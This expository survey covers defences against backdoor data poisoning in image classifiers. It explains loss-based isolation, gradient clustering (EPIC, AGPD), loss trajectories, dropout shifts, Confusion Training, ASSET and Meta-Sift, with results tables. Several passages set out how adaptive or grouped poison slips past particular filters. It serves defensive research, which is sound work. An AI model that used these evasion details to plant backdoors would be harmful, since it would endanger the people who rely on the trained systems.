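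*Temporal Poisoning* (2026) tested activation clustering and spectral signatures on clean-label backdoors in spiking neural networks, which compute with timed pulses. It reports only one positive detection result across its defenses. The study helped the two filters somewhat by capping the number of clean examples while keeping all the poisoned ones. On one dataset, this raised the poisoned share from 10% to about 16.5%.

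Inspecting the trained network instead of the data doesn't avoid the difficulty. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) attaches small trainable components, called adapters, to a network to look for the target class. Dirty-label attacks gave that class an unusually high score, but Narcissus gave it an unusually low one. When the study treated both extremes as suspicious, it could find Narcissus's target but missed most dirty-label targets and rated clean networks as more suspicious than backdoored ones.

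## Loss, gradients and forgetting as warning signs

The filters described so far are all applied to a network after training. By then it has fitted nearly every example, clean or poisoned, and the two groups may lie close together. However, the network may have learned them at different speeds or through different features. A defender who controls the training can record this history, usually by tracking the loss, which measures the network's error on each example. For a classifier, the loss is normally $\ell=-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the example's label.

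### Poison that the network learns first

A network needs many passes through the data to learn what speed-limit signs have in common in rain, in shadow and at odd angles. It learns a sticker used as a backdoor trigger faster, because the sticker looks much the same every time and always comes with the same label. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the average loss on poisoned and clean examples. The loss on poisoned examples fell faster in every case, and for six of the attacks it was almost zero after two epochs. Stronger attacks and higher poisoning rates made it fall faster.

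Removing the examples with the lowest loss is still unreliable. Some poisoned examples keep a high loss even when the average is low, and many clean ones also reach a low loss as training continues. The isolation step of Anti-Backdoor Learning therefore stops the clean losses from falling too far. For the first 20 epochs, it replaces the usual loss with

$$\mathcal{L} = \operatorname{sign}(\ell-\gamma)\cdot\ell$$

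where the loss threshold $\gamma$ is 0.5. A loss of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 61%. Below that probability, training proceeds as usual. Above it, the sign flips and training pushes the probability back down, so clean examples hover around the threshold. The reversal applies to poisoned examples too, but the researchers argue that their loss drops too quickly for it to hold them there. The defender then isolates the examples with the lowest loss. The share isolated, called the isolation rate, is 1% by default.

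With a patch trigger and a 10% poisoning rate, all the isolated images from CIFAR-10, a traffic-sign dataset and a small subset of ImageNet were poisoned. Without the threshold, the poisoned share of isolated images was only 26%, 89% and 21%, respectively.

However, the 500 isolated CIFAR-10 images were only a tenth of the poison. When Li and colleagues discarded them and retrained from scratch, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time. Discarding 20% of the data instead lowered the success rate to 11.2%, but at least half of those 10,000 images must have been clean. Anti-Backdoor Learning uses the isolated images to make the network unlearn the trigger, which requires only a small sample of purely poisoned images. A filter has to find nearly all the poison, so the isolation rate would have to be at least as high as the poisoning rate, which the defender doesn't know.

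### Poison that the network never learns

Poisoned examples can also stand out by keeping a high loss. *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy* (Du, Jia and Song, 2019) used differentially private training, which limits how much a network can learn from any single example. Each example has a gradient, a vector that describes how changing the weights would change its loss. Private training shortens any gradient longer than a limit $C$ to length $C$, sums the gradients and then adds random noise.

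Suppose a batch contains 198 clean images with gradients of length 0.1 and two poisoned images with gradients of length 10, and the gradients within each group point the same way. The clean gradients sum to length 19.8 and the poisoned ones to 20. Clipping each gradient to length at most $C=1$ reduces the poisoned sum to 2 and leaves the clean sum unchanged. The network then learns little from the poison, so the defender can use the loss as the outlier score and flag the images with the highest scores.

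Du and colleagues define an outlier as an example whose loss exceeds the average by at least $T$ under the best possible model. They prove a lower bound on the gap that remains after private training. Leaving out two terms that only weaken the guarantee, the bound is

$$T-2\big(\xi+e^{c\epsilon}-1\big)$$

Here $c$ is the number of outliers, $\epsilon$ is the privacy level, and $\xi$ measures how far noisy training falls short of the best model. A smaller $\epsilon$ requires more noise, which raises $\xi$. The theorem shows why the amount of noise matters, but it guarantees little in practice. It scales losses to between 0 and 1, so with 600 poisoned examples the bound is useless once $\epsilon$ reaches about 0.0007.

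The experiments were more encouraging. The researchers poisoned MNIST with nearly the same next-digit attack used in the original test of activation clustering. They scored detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if, at every detection rate, most flagged examples are poisoned. Random guessing would give a score equal to the share of examples that were poisoned.

| Poisoned share of the training set | Ordinary training | Clipping only | Clipping with the best noise level |
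|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 73.0% | 91.2% | 92.6% |
| 1% | 27.0% | 92.1% | 95.1% |
| 5% | 14.9% | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Most of the improvement came from clipping. At 1% poison, clipping also reduced the attack success rate from 97.1% to 0.35%, which confirms that the network had barely learned the trigger. Accuracy on clean digits fell from 99.0% to 97.8%. The noise can make each epoch up to 80 times slower.

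Choosing the right amount of noise is also hard without knowing how many outliers there are. In a related test, the researchers hid pictures of letters among the digits. The same noise level raised the detection score from 72.2% to 97.1% when letters made up 10% of the data, but lowered it from 99.9% to 90.2% when they made up 0.1%. Rare clean examples can also keep a high loss. The method may miss clean-label poison too, because a network can fit a correctly labeled image without learning its trigger.

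### What makes poison easy or hard to fit

Even without private training, a random poisoned digit had a higher loss than a random clean one about 95% of the time when 1% of the training data was poisoned. Clean digits are very easy to learn, and in this attack the network had to recognize both the trigger and the original digit to predict the poisoned label, whereas an attack with a single target class requires only the trigger.

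Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, compared the isolation step with filters that use final representations. On CIFAR-10, the isolation step flagged about 5,000 images in each test. All the attacks below poisoned 10% of the training set except the clean-label attack, which poisoned 5%:

| Attack | Detection rate, isolation step | Detection rate, SCAn |
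|---|---|---|
| Patch | 89.7% | 96.0% |
| Blended | 82.1% | 99.6% |
| Clean-label, one trigger per image | 90.3% | 0% |
| TaCT | 33.8% | 100% |
| Warped images | 18.9% | 87.4% |
| Input-aware | 0.2% | 99.2% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 0.1% | 99.2% |

The clean-label attack shows the advantage of using the training history. Activation clustering and Beatrix missed all of the poisoned examples, and spectral signatures found 0.4% of them.

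The last two rows show the opposite. On Adaptive-Blend, the isolation step flagged about four poisoned images and 4,995 clean ones. A random choice would have included about 500 poisoned images, so this poison must have had a higher loss than most clean data. Yuan and colleagues explain that networks need more epochs to learn triggers that vary between images. SCAn's success on Adaptive-Blend is consistent with its failure in the tests by Qi and colleagues, because this attack used about 5,000 poisoned images and theirs used 150.

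*Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) also found that poisoned examples can have a lower or higher loss than clean ones, depending on the attack. Examples poisoned with a source-agnostic patch had a lower loss throughout training, but those with source-specific poison often had a higher one. In Narcissus, a clean-label attack that poisoned only 0.05% of the training set, the poisoned examples always had a higher loss.

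Poison is easy to fit when the same trigger appears often and always has the same label. It is harder to fit when the trigger is rare or varied, when cover examples contradict it, or when the network must also recognize the source class. Clean examples can also be easy or hard to fit. A plain, well-lit stop sign may have a very low loss, while one half-covered in snow may have a very high one.

### Poison with isolated gradients

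The loss is a single number, so two examples can have the same loss even when their gradients point in different directions. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, use these gradient differences in a filter called EPIC, which removes examples during training. They designed it mainly for clean-label attacks on a single test image, such as feature collision.

EPIC uses the gradient $g_i$ of each example's loss with respect to the input of the last layer. Within each class $V_c$, it chooses a set $S$ of representative examples, called medoids, to minimize

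$$\sum_{i\in V_c}\ \min_{j\in S}\ \lVert g_i-g_j\rVert$$

EPIC then assigns each example to its nearest medoid. A medoid's outlier score is the number of examples assigned to it, including itself, and EPIC drops every medoid with a score of 1. For example, if the gradients are the single numbers 1, 1.1, 1.2, 5, 5.1 and 9, three medoids give groups of three, two and one, and EPIC drops the example at 9. EPIC makes its first removal after a warm-up of 10 to 30 epochs, then repeats the procedure every few epochs with fresh gradients.

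In gradient matching attacks on models trained from scratch, only about 8% of the 500 poisoned images were needed for the attack to work. These effective images began as different pictures, so their gradients moved toward that of the mislabeled test image from different directions and became isolated early in training. Filtering by high loss or low confidence removed more clean images and still left many effective poisoned ones.

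Across 100 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, EPIC reduced the success rate of the gradient matching attack from 45% to 1%. Accuracy fell from 95.0% to 90.3%, which suggests that EPIC also removed many useful clean images. In a shorter training run, EPIC reduced the attack's success rate from 25% to 2.7%. The nearest-neighbor filter reduced it to 21%, spectral signatures to 17% and activation clustering to 9%.

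EPIC did less well on Sleeper Agent, a backdoor that also matches gradients. It cut the attack's success rate from 78.5% to 11.6%, but accuracy dropped by about six percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could evade EPIC by creating groups of effective poison with similar gradients. In the numerical example above, adding a second poisoned point at 9.1 would be enough to protect both from EPIC. Ordinary backdoors may form such groups automatically, because all their examples teach the network the same trigger.

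### The geometry of activation gradients

The filter by Yuan and colleagues, called AGPD, uses a different gradient, which measures how changing the activations would affect the network's score for the given label. Two images may have similar representations even though different features support their label. For an image $x$ with label $y$, the activation gradient at a layer with height $H$ and width $W$ is

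$$g(x)=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\frac{\partial f_y(x)}{\partial a_{h,w}}$$

where $f_y$ is the score for the label and $a_{h,w}$ contains the activations of all channels at one position. The result has one number per channel.

AGPD compares only the directions of these vectors. It takes a verified clean image $x_0$ from the class and finds the image $x_*$ whose gradient forms the largest angle with that of $x_0$. Let $\theta_0(x)$ and $\theta_*(x)$ be the angles from an image's gradient to those two. The dispersion of a class with $n$ images is

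$$\rho=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\big(\cos\theta_0(x_i)-\cos\theta_*(x_i)\big)^2}$$

It is near 0 when all the gradients point the same way and can reach 2 when some point in opposite directions. AGPD treats a class as poisoned if its dispersion is unusually high, using the same median rule and $e^2$ cutoff as SCAn. It then scores every image in that class:

$$s(x)=\frac{1-\cos\theta_*(x)}{\big(1-\cos\theta_*(x)\big)+\big(1-\cos\theta_0(x)\big)}$$

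A low score suggests that an image is poisoned. If the two reference gradients are 90 degrees apart, an image whose gradient is 10 degrees from the clean reference scores 0.98, and one whose gradient is 85 degrees from it in the same plane scores 0.004. AGPD removes images that score below 0.05, finds a new farthest image and repeats. It stops once the distribution of scores has stabilized.

With ten verified images per class, AGPD removed an average of 96.7% of the poisoned images and 0.17% of the clean ones across twelve attacks on CIFAR-10. It removed 99.8% of the poisoned images in one of these, the clean-label attack in the table above. For the patch attack, the silhouette score for the true split between clean and poisoned images was 0.53 with activations and 0.66 with activation gradients.

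Despite these averages, AGPD removed only 90.1% of the patch poison, leaving about 497 of 5,000 images. These would probably be enough to restore the backdoor, because they make up about 1% of the filtered dataset, and four of the six attacks that Li and colleagues tested at a 0.5% poisoning rate succeeded almost every time. The median rule can't detect attacks that poison every class, so AGPD adds a fixed dispersion cutoff of 0.3 for them.

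### Forgetting events and loss trajectories

A defender can also look for changes over the whole course of training. The simplest measure counts forgetting events, which occur when the network gives an example its training label at one check and a different label at the next. If $\hat y_i^{\,t}$ is the prediction for example $i$ at check $t$ and $y_i$ is its given label, the count is

$$F_i=\sum_t \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_i^{\,t}=y_i \ \text{ and }\ \hat y_i^{\,t+1}\ne y_i\big]$$

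An example that the network gets right, wrong, right, right and wrong in turn has two forgetting events. If the network learns a trigger in the first two epochs, the examples containing it should have few forgetting events, but so should easy clean images. Triggers that are harder to learn may produce more, as rare clean images do. The count also misses changes in confidence. An example's loss can vary between 0.05 and 0.45 without any forgetting, because the probability of its label stays above 63%.

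A loss trajectory records these smaller changes by storing the loss after every epoch. *BaDLoss*, a filter from *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024), compares each trajectory $s_i$ with its $k$ nearest trajectories $N_k(i)$ from verified clean examples:

$$\text{score}(i)=\log\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in N_k(i)}\lVert s_i-s_j\rVert\Big)$$

This score can flag poison that the network learns unusually quickly or slowly. The defender still has to choose what fraction of the dataset to reject.

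Gao and colleagues designed their filter, Telltale, to work without verified data or a preset number of removals. They found that clean and poisoned trajectories overlapped heavily even with a simple patch trigger. The differences became clearer after training had nearly converged, so Telltale discards the earlier part of each trajectory. A small network then compresses the rest into a shorter sequence $z$, and a Fourier transform breaks that sequence into frequencies:

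$$\hat z_k=\sum_{t=0}^{m-1}z_t\,e^{-2\pi i kt/m}$$

where $m$ is its length. For example, the sequences 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, 0.2, 0, 0.2 have the same average. At the highest frequency, the first has an amplitude of 0 and the second an amplitude of 0.4.

Telltale uses both the amplitude and the phase, which is each wave's shift in time. The Fourier transform preserves distances up to a constant factor, so any improvement must come from treating amplitude and phase as separate features. Finally, the filter uses DBSCAN, which clusters points by finding dense groups. Unlike k-means, DBSCAN can return a single cluster, so it doesn't have to split a clean dataset.

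On CIFAR-10, with a patch trigger and 1% of the training images poisoned, Telltale flagged 99.9% of the poisoned images and 0.17% of the clean ones. It therefore flagged about 84 clean images along with about 500 poisoned ones, and most filters remove far more clean images than that.

Detection was slightly lower for two less effective attacks, at 97.3% for warped images and 97.2% for invisible triggers that vary between images. Gao and colleagues suggest that some poisoned images don't contribute to the backdoor and so behave like clean ones. At a 5% poisoning rate, the method missed about 67 poisoned images from the warped-image attack. It also requires the defender to keep training after the network has converged, by which time the network has already learned the backdoor.

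### Prediction shifts under dropout

A defender who has only the finished network can test how easily its predictions change. *PSBD* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does this with dropout, which randomly sets some activations to zero. In poisoned CIFAR-10 networks, dropout often changed the predictions for clean images to the target class but usually left those for poisoned images unchanged. The paper suggests that training biases the network toward the target class, and that this bias takes over when dropout removes the features of a clean image.

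If $c$ is the original prediction and $P_c$ its probability, the outlier score is

$$\text{PSU}(x)=P_c(x)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}P_c^{(i)}(x)$$

where the second term is the average over $k$ passes with dropout. The researchers use three passes. An image whose probability falls from 0.95 to 0.25 scores 0.70, while one that falls from 0.99 to 0.97 scores only 0.02 and looks more suspicious.

PSBD needs a clean set 5% as large as the training set, but the clean set doesn't need labels. The defender uses it to choose a dropout rate at which about 80% of the clean predictions shift and the difference from the training set is largest. The filter then removes every training image that scores below the clean set's 25th percentile. The 2026 comparison of detectors by Yang and colleagues includes both PSBD and AGPD.

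Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, PSBD removed an average of 99.4% of the poisoned images and 13.6% of the clean ones. Against Adaptive-Blend at a 1% poisoning rate, it removed 98.2% of the poisoned images and 18.4% of the clean ones, which is 491 poisoned images and about 9,100 clean ones. The threshold doesn't become stricter when poison is rare, so a dataset without any poison could also lose thousands of images.

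The results also depend on how well the network learns the dataset. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, PSBD caught only 88.6% of the invisible, image-specific poison and removed 20.9% of the clean images. The researchers attribute this to the network's difficulty extracting useful features, which also lowered its accuracy on clean images.

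## Cleaning data with a model trained on that data

Like nearly all the filters so far, PSBD takes its measurements from a network trained on the suspect data. This is circular because the defender looks for the poison using a network whose responses the poison helped determine. The adaptive poisons of Qi and colleagues exploit this by changing the representations that a filter will later inspect. A companion paper, *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022), calls the usual procedure the post-hoc workflow, in which the defender lets the attack succeed and then relies on signs of it that the attacker may have weakened.

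Those signs also depend on the network. Adaptive-Blend's poison was much more separate from the clean images in a network with 11.2 million weights than in one with 270,000. With the larger network, SPECTRE removed 90.2% of this poison, compared with 6.9% in the team's earlier tests. It also discarded about 1,000 clean images, far more than before, but even removing that many images at random from the target class alone would have caught only about a fifth of the poison.

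The defender also has to guess how much poison there is and which class contains it. Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *ASSET*, tested spectral signatures on a patch attack with different amounts of poison. The filter missed all 25 poisoned images in one test, 37 of 500 in another, and 7,963 of 25,000 in a third.

A filter that misses a small share of the poisoned examples can still leave a working backdoor. Filtering with spectral signatures removed 95.6% of 2,500 poisoned images, but the attack still succeeded 48.4% of the time after retraining. Pan and colleagues found that a little over 30 remaining images could be enough for a success rate above 30%.

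### Filtering more than once

One remedy is to remove the suspicious examples, train a new network and filter again. This can help when one group of poisoned examples hides another. If an attacker uses two triggers, the stronger one may determine the top direction in the first round, and the weaker one may do so in the second. It can also help when poison makes up nearly half of a class, because removing slightly more poisoned than clean examples leaves the poison a smaller minority, which is easier to find in the next round.

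Repeating the filtering is less useful when the remaining poisoned examples are hard to detect but still enough for the attack to work. In the two-pixel attack by Hayase and colleagues, the first round would leave 328 of 500 poisoned images. The same filter found almost nothing when the attack started with 250, so a second round would probably remove few of those 328.

If the first round removes only clean examples, the next network trains on a slightly higher share of poison. Repeated rounds also use up the clean data quickly. With a bound of 500, four rounds of spectral signatures would discard 30,000 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10.

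### Hats, tennis balls and antlers

Better measurements may not solve the whole problem. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, no filter can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and kept the label "cat". Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the trained network more likely to classify it as "cat". The hats worked as a backdoor trigger, but cat pictures could also contain hats without any attacker.

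If an attacker and an innocent photographer create exactly the same dataset, a filter that sees only the data must produce the same result for both, so it either misses the attack or discards genuine pictures.

An attacker could also use a natural backdoor, like those that Tao and colleagues searched for. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make ordinary ImageNet networks label it "tennis ball", and earlier researchers found that antlers push CIFAR-10 networks toward "deer". Robust statistics avoids this problem by assuming that clean data follows a known kind of distribution, such as a Gaussian, but nobody has a comparable description of natural images.

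Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defense relies on an assumption, stated or not. Some assume that poison forms a separate cluster, others that the trigger is small, and others that poison doesn't help the network classify clean examples. An attacker can try to violate any of these assumptions. Filtering can still work, but its success depends on how well the filter's assumption fits the attack.

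### Treating the backdoor as the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature $\phi$ is anything an image either has or lacks, such as cat ears or a sticker. Let $f(z;S')$ be the score that a network trained on $S'$ gives to the label of example $z$, minus its highest score for any other label. For examples with the feature, the average output when exactly $k$ training examples have it is

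$$g_\phi(k)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(z;S')\ \big|\ k\text{ examples in }S'\text{ have }\phi,\ z\notin S'\big]$$

and the strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more:

$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k)$$

Adding a picture of a rare dog breed to the training set helps the network recognize other dogs of that breed, so the breed is a strong feature. Adding another picture with grass in it changes little, so grass is a weak feature. A backdoor must be a strong feature at some number of poisoned examples, because the trigger has no effect on the network's output when no training example contains it and controls the output when enough of them do.

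To measure strength without knowing the trigger, the researchers use datamodels, which predict a network's output from the list of examples it trained on. Each training example $i$ receives a weight $w_{z,i}$ for its effect on the output for $z$, and the prediction is the sum of the weights of the examples present. For a group $P$ of $p$ examples among $n$, the estimated strength is

$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{z\in P}\Big(\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i\in P}w_{z,i}-\frac{1}{n-p}\sum_{i\notin P}w_{z,i}\Big)$$

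If members of the group raise each other's output by 0.02 on average and other examples raise it by 0.001, the strength is the difference, 0.019. The filter looks for the group with the highest strength. The researchers prove that this group contains all the poisoned examples and no others if the trigger is sufficiently stronger than every other feature with equally many examples and the datamodels are accurate enough.

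Finding the best group exactly is computationally infeasible, and the defender doesn't know its size. The filter therefore tries ten sizes from 10 to 5,120. For each size, it starts from 1,000 random groups and swaps examples in and out as long as the strength increases. Examples that appear in many of the resulting groups get high outlier scores, though appearances in larger groups count less. The filter then removes the 10% of examples with the highest scores.

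Each experiment required training 100,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, which took 16 graphics processors about a day. The table compares attack success rates with those for spectral signatures and Inverse Self-Paced Learning, an earlier method that assumes poison doesn't improve accuracy on clean examples:

| Attack | No filter | Spectral signatures | Inverse Self-Paced Learning | Strongest feature |
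|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label, first trigger, 1.5% of the training set | 87.9% | 73.8% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Dirty-label, first trigger, 5% | 96.4% | 95.4% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Dirty-label, second trigger, 1.5% | 50.5% | 10.4% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Dirty-label, second trigger, 5% | 99.2% | 95.9% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| Clean-label with distortion, less poison | 15.7% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Clean-label with distortion, more poison | 58.6% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
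| Clean-label without distortion, less poison | 26.1% | 9.2% | 9.9% | 3.6% |
| Clean-label without distortion, more poison | 50.6% | 24.7% | 26.1% | 3.4% |

The new method stopped all eight attacks, but it had a clear advantage over Inverse Self-Paced Learning only in the last two rows. It also discarded more of the useful data. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from about 87% to 83.4–85.1%, compared with 85.9–86.5% for Inverse Self-Paced Learning.

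### Where the assumption fails

In the second row of the table, the assumption failed at first. The researchers knew which images were poisoned, so they could check how well estimated strength separated them from the clean ones. The AUROC was at least 97% in seven settings but only 60.9% in this one. A random half of the data contained about 1,250 poisoned images, enough for the network to learn the trigger fully. Adding one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. When the researchers trained on random 30% subsets instead, the AUROC rose to 99.3%. They also removed 20% of the data in this setting instead of 10%.

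A real defender couldn't diagnose the problem this way, because the check requires knowing which images are poisoned. The defender would instead have to try several subset sizes and train a large set of networks for each. The failure also shows a gap in the argument that an effective backdoor must be strong. The output has to rise steeply at some point as the amount of poison goes from none to all of it, but not necessarily at the amount in the random subsets.

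The eight settings did not include the Adaptive-Blend or Adaptive-Patch attacks. These attacks use cover examples that weaken the link between the trigger and the target class, which would probably lower the measured strength even though the attack still works.

Assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature also doesn't help determine whether a dataset was poisoned. An unpoisoned dataset has a strongest feature too, perhaps a rare breed of dog, and this filter would remove the pictures that contain it. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that a natural feature stronger than the planted one would make a better trigger, so a defense has no reason to prefer removing the planted one. That makes sense if the aim is to limit how easily anyone can manipulate the network, but less so if it is to preserve genuine data.

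### What a small clean set adds

Pan and colleagues make a theoretical argument that seems to contradict the one about hats. For two distributions $P_1$ and $P_2$ that are equally likely, the best possible detector has an error rate of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1-\lVert P_1-P_2\rVert_{TV}\big)$$

where the last term is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If poisoned images never occur naturally, the distance is 1 and a perfect detector exists.

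The two arguments are compatible. Pan and colleagues assume that clean data never contains anything like the poison, which is false for the hats. Even where the assumption holds and a perfect detector exists, the defender may not know how to find it. A reference set helps because the defender can use its examples of normal data to change how the network trains.

### Confusion Training

Qi and colleagues do this in Confusion Training, a filter that deliberately prevents a network from learning the real features. The defender starts with a network trained on the suspect data and continues training it on two batches at a time. One comes from the suspect data with its given labels. The other comes from a small clean set, 2,000 images by default, with random wrong labels. The combined loss is

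$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{\ell_{\text{suspect}}+(\lambda-1)\,\ell_{\text{confusion}}}{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is large enough for the wrong labels to dominate.

Suppose the clean set contains ordinary stop signs, labelled "yield" in one step and "no entry" in the next, so the network can no longer use the red octagon to predict the label. None of these pictures has a sticker, so the network keeps the rule "sticker means speed limit". After training, the filter flags every example whose given label the network still predicts.

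The wrong labels have to change at every step, because otherwise the network could memorize them along with the whole training set, and the filter would flag everything. They also always differ from the correct label, so the network should get clean examples right less often than random guessing would, which is 10% of the time with ten classes. The clean set doesn't need labels, because the defender can use the first network's predictions to decide which label to avoid.

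Confusion Training also filters the data repeatedly, but it removes mostly clean examples instead of suspected poison. After each round, it drops the examples with the highest loss and trains the next network on the rest. If 150 of 50,000 images are poisoned and each round halves the set without losing any poison, the poisoned share rises from 0.3% to 9.6% after five rounds, so the signal gets stronger. This works only if the first round gives most of the poison low loss, since later networks cannot learn a trigger that is no longer in their training data.

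Finally, the filter looks for the target class with a test similar to SCAn's, to avoid removing examples from other classes. The table shows detection rates for three attacks designed to reduce separation, with the false removal rate of Confusion Training in the last column:

| Dataset | Attack | Spectral signatures | SCAn | SPECTRE | Confusion Training | Clean images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
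| CIFAR-10 | TaCT | 25.3% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adaptive-Patch | 1.1% | 0% | 77.8% | 96.0% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adaptive-Blend | 51.6% | 0% | 90.2% | 96.2% | 3.5% |
| Traffic signs | TaCT | 98.7% | 100% | 0% | 98.5% | 2.4% |
| Traffic signs | Adaptive-Patch | 64.7% | 0% | 0% | 94.2% | 2.6% |
| Traffic signs | Adaptive-Blend | 43.4% | 0% | 0% | 98.3% | 1.6% |

After retraining, the two adaptive attacks succeeded at most 2.2% of the time. Adaptive poison that is hard to find in an ordinary network's representations can therefore be easy to find in those of a network trained differently. On ImageNet, Confusion Training removed at least 99.5% of the poison from three simpler attacks and only 0.1% of the clean images.

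The filter needs enough clean data and a suitable network. With 250 clean images, it still removed 84.3% of the Adaptive-Patch poison and 92.7% of the Adaptive-Blend poison, but it discarded 17% to 21% of the clean images. It often failed with VGG-16 and DenseNet-121, which the researchers attribute to these networks being harder to train. In the 2026 comparison by Yang and colleagues, Confusion Training had 30 clean images per class, and it and seven other filters had lower average detection rates than the researchers' own filter.

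### Triggers that depend on real features

Confusion Training assumes that the network can still learn the trigger after it has lost the real features. Qi and colleagues tested this with an attack that changes each triggered image's label to the next class, so the network has to recognize the original class too. The filter removed 86.6% of this poison, and 83.6% of the poison in an attack that used rotation as the trigger instead of an added pattern. After retraining, both attacks succeeded less than 8% of the time.

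Pan and colleagues found that Confusion Training detected none of the 25 poisoned images in the Narcissus attack, whose optimized trigger resembles features of the target class. The wrong labels that Confusion Training uses to break the link between those features and the class probably weaken the trigger as well.

It also failed when there was a lot of poison. With a patch trigger, it removed nearly all of 10,000 poisoned images but none of 25,000. With a blended trigger, it missed 3,659 of 10,000. Pan and colleagues suggest that its settings suit lower poisoning rates.

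### Opposing objectives in ASSET

Their own filter, ASSET, gives clean and suspect data opposite objectives. The defender trains a detector network by alternating between a step that lowers the loss on a clean set $D_b$ and one that raises it on the suspect data $D_s$:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{|D_b|}\sum_{x\in D_b}\mathcal{L}(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x\in D_s}\mathcal{L}(x)$$

Clean images in the suspect data resemble the clean set, so the two steps roughly cancel out for them. Only the second step affects features unique to the poisoned images, so those images should end up with a high loss.

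For data without labels, the loss is the variance of the network's scores across classes. Scores of 3, 3 and 3 have a variance of 0, while scores of 9, 0 and 0 have a variance of 18. Training pushes clean images toward equal scores and poisoned ones toward unequal scores. When labels are available, the second step uses the ordinary classification loss instead.

This simple version has trouble with rare poison. If 0.05% of the images are poisoned, only about one in 16 batches of 128 contains a poisoned image, and clean images dominate the step that is supposed to raise the loss on poison. It also has trouble with triggers that take a long time to learn, because the detector may memorize both datasets first.

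ASSET therefore adds a second, smaller optimization within each batch. It trains a two-layer network to output 0 for the clean set and 1 for the suspect batch, using as input the outputs of a network trained on the poisoned data. The labels conflict for clean images, which appear in both sets, but the two-layer network can learn to output values near 1 for poisoned ones. Only the examples with the highest values go on to the step that raises the loss. This brings back some of the circularity, since the poison shaped the outputs used to select these examples. But the selection only has to be mostly poison for the main detector to find the rest.

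To set the final threshold, the filter ignores the half of the data with the highest loss, fits a Gaussian to the other half and flags examples that fit it very poorly. The defender doesn't have to estimate the amount of poison but must assume it is less than about half of the data.

Pan and colleagues gave ASSET 1,000 unlabelled clean images and tested it on seven attacks on CIFAR-10. On average, it removed 95.8% of the poison and 1.5% of the clean images, while Confusion Training, given the same number of clean images, removed 83.5% of the poison and 5.0% of the clean images. ASSET found 23 of the 25 Narcissus images, which reduced the attack success rate from 99.7% to 9.7%. Its weakest result was on warped images, where it removed 90.7% of the poison and 8.1% of the clean images. The seven attacks did not include the two adaptive ones.

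ASSET also works in self-supervised learning, where a network first learns representations from unlabelled images. Confusion Training cannot be used there because it requires labels. In three attacks on self-supervised learning, ASSET removed 91.5% to 97.4% of the poison, while the best of the other filters averaged 25.7%.

### One poisoned image in the clean set

Confusion Training and ASSET both need a set of examples that contains no poison. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens when a supposedly clean set does contain some. One filter in the study looks for unusual frequencies in images and uses 100 examples assumed to be clean. In a patch attack, the filter found 99.95% of the poisoned examples when all 100 were clean, but only 3.11% when one was poisoned.

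Contamination is so damaging because a filter uses the clean set to define normal data. In ASSET, a triggered image in that set would lower the loss on the trigger and cancel the step meant to expose it. In Confusion Training, the network would usually predict the target class for such an image, so its random wrong label would always be a different class. The network would then learn to ignore the trigger.

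A small clean set also gives each of its images a large influence. With batches of equal size, Confusion Training uses each image in a clean set of 2,000 about 25 times as often as each image in a training set of 50,000, not counting the extra weight on wrong labels.

Choosing images at random is therefore risky. A random sample of 1,000 from a dataset with 0.3% poison would contain three poisoned images on average and would be clean only about 5% of the time. Human inspection is not reliable enough either. In this paper's annotator study, which Han and colleagues cite, people missed about 11% of the poison when the attack used wrong labels.

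Keeping only the examples that an existing filter scores as least suspicious can still leave many poisoned ones. Zeng and colleagues tried this on a patch attack that poisoned a third of the target class. Of the 100 images in that class with the lowest spectral signatures scores, only 76 were clean, compared with about 67 in a random sample of 100.

### Finding a clean subset with Meta-Sift

Meta-Sift looks for a division of the dataset in which a network trained on one part does badly on the other. If $B$ is the part used for training, the problem is

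$$\max_B\sum_{i\notin B}\ell\big(\theta^*(B),z_i\big),\qquad \theta^*(B)=\arg\min_\theta\sum_{j\in B}\ell(\theta,z_j)$$

where $B$ must contain most of the data. A network trained only on clean road signs will give a high loss to a stop sign labelled as a speed limit, so the best division should put the poison outside $B$.

Meta-Sift cannot try every division of the data, so it gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 instead of assigning it to one side. A small second network calculates these weights from the losses. After one ordinary pass through the data, the two networks train together for another pass. Meta-Sift does this with five pairs of networks, gives each pair randomly cropped, rotated and blurred copies of the images, and averages the weights. It then keeps the images with the highest weights in each class.

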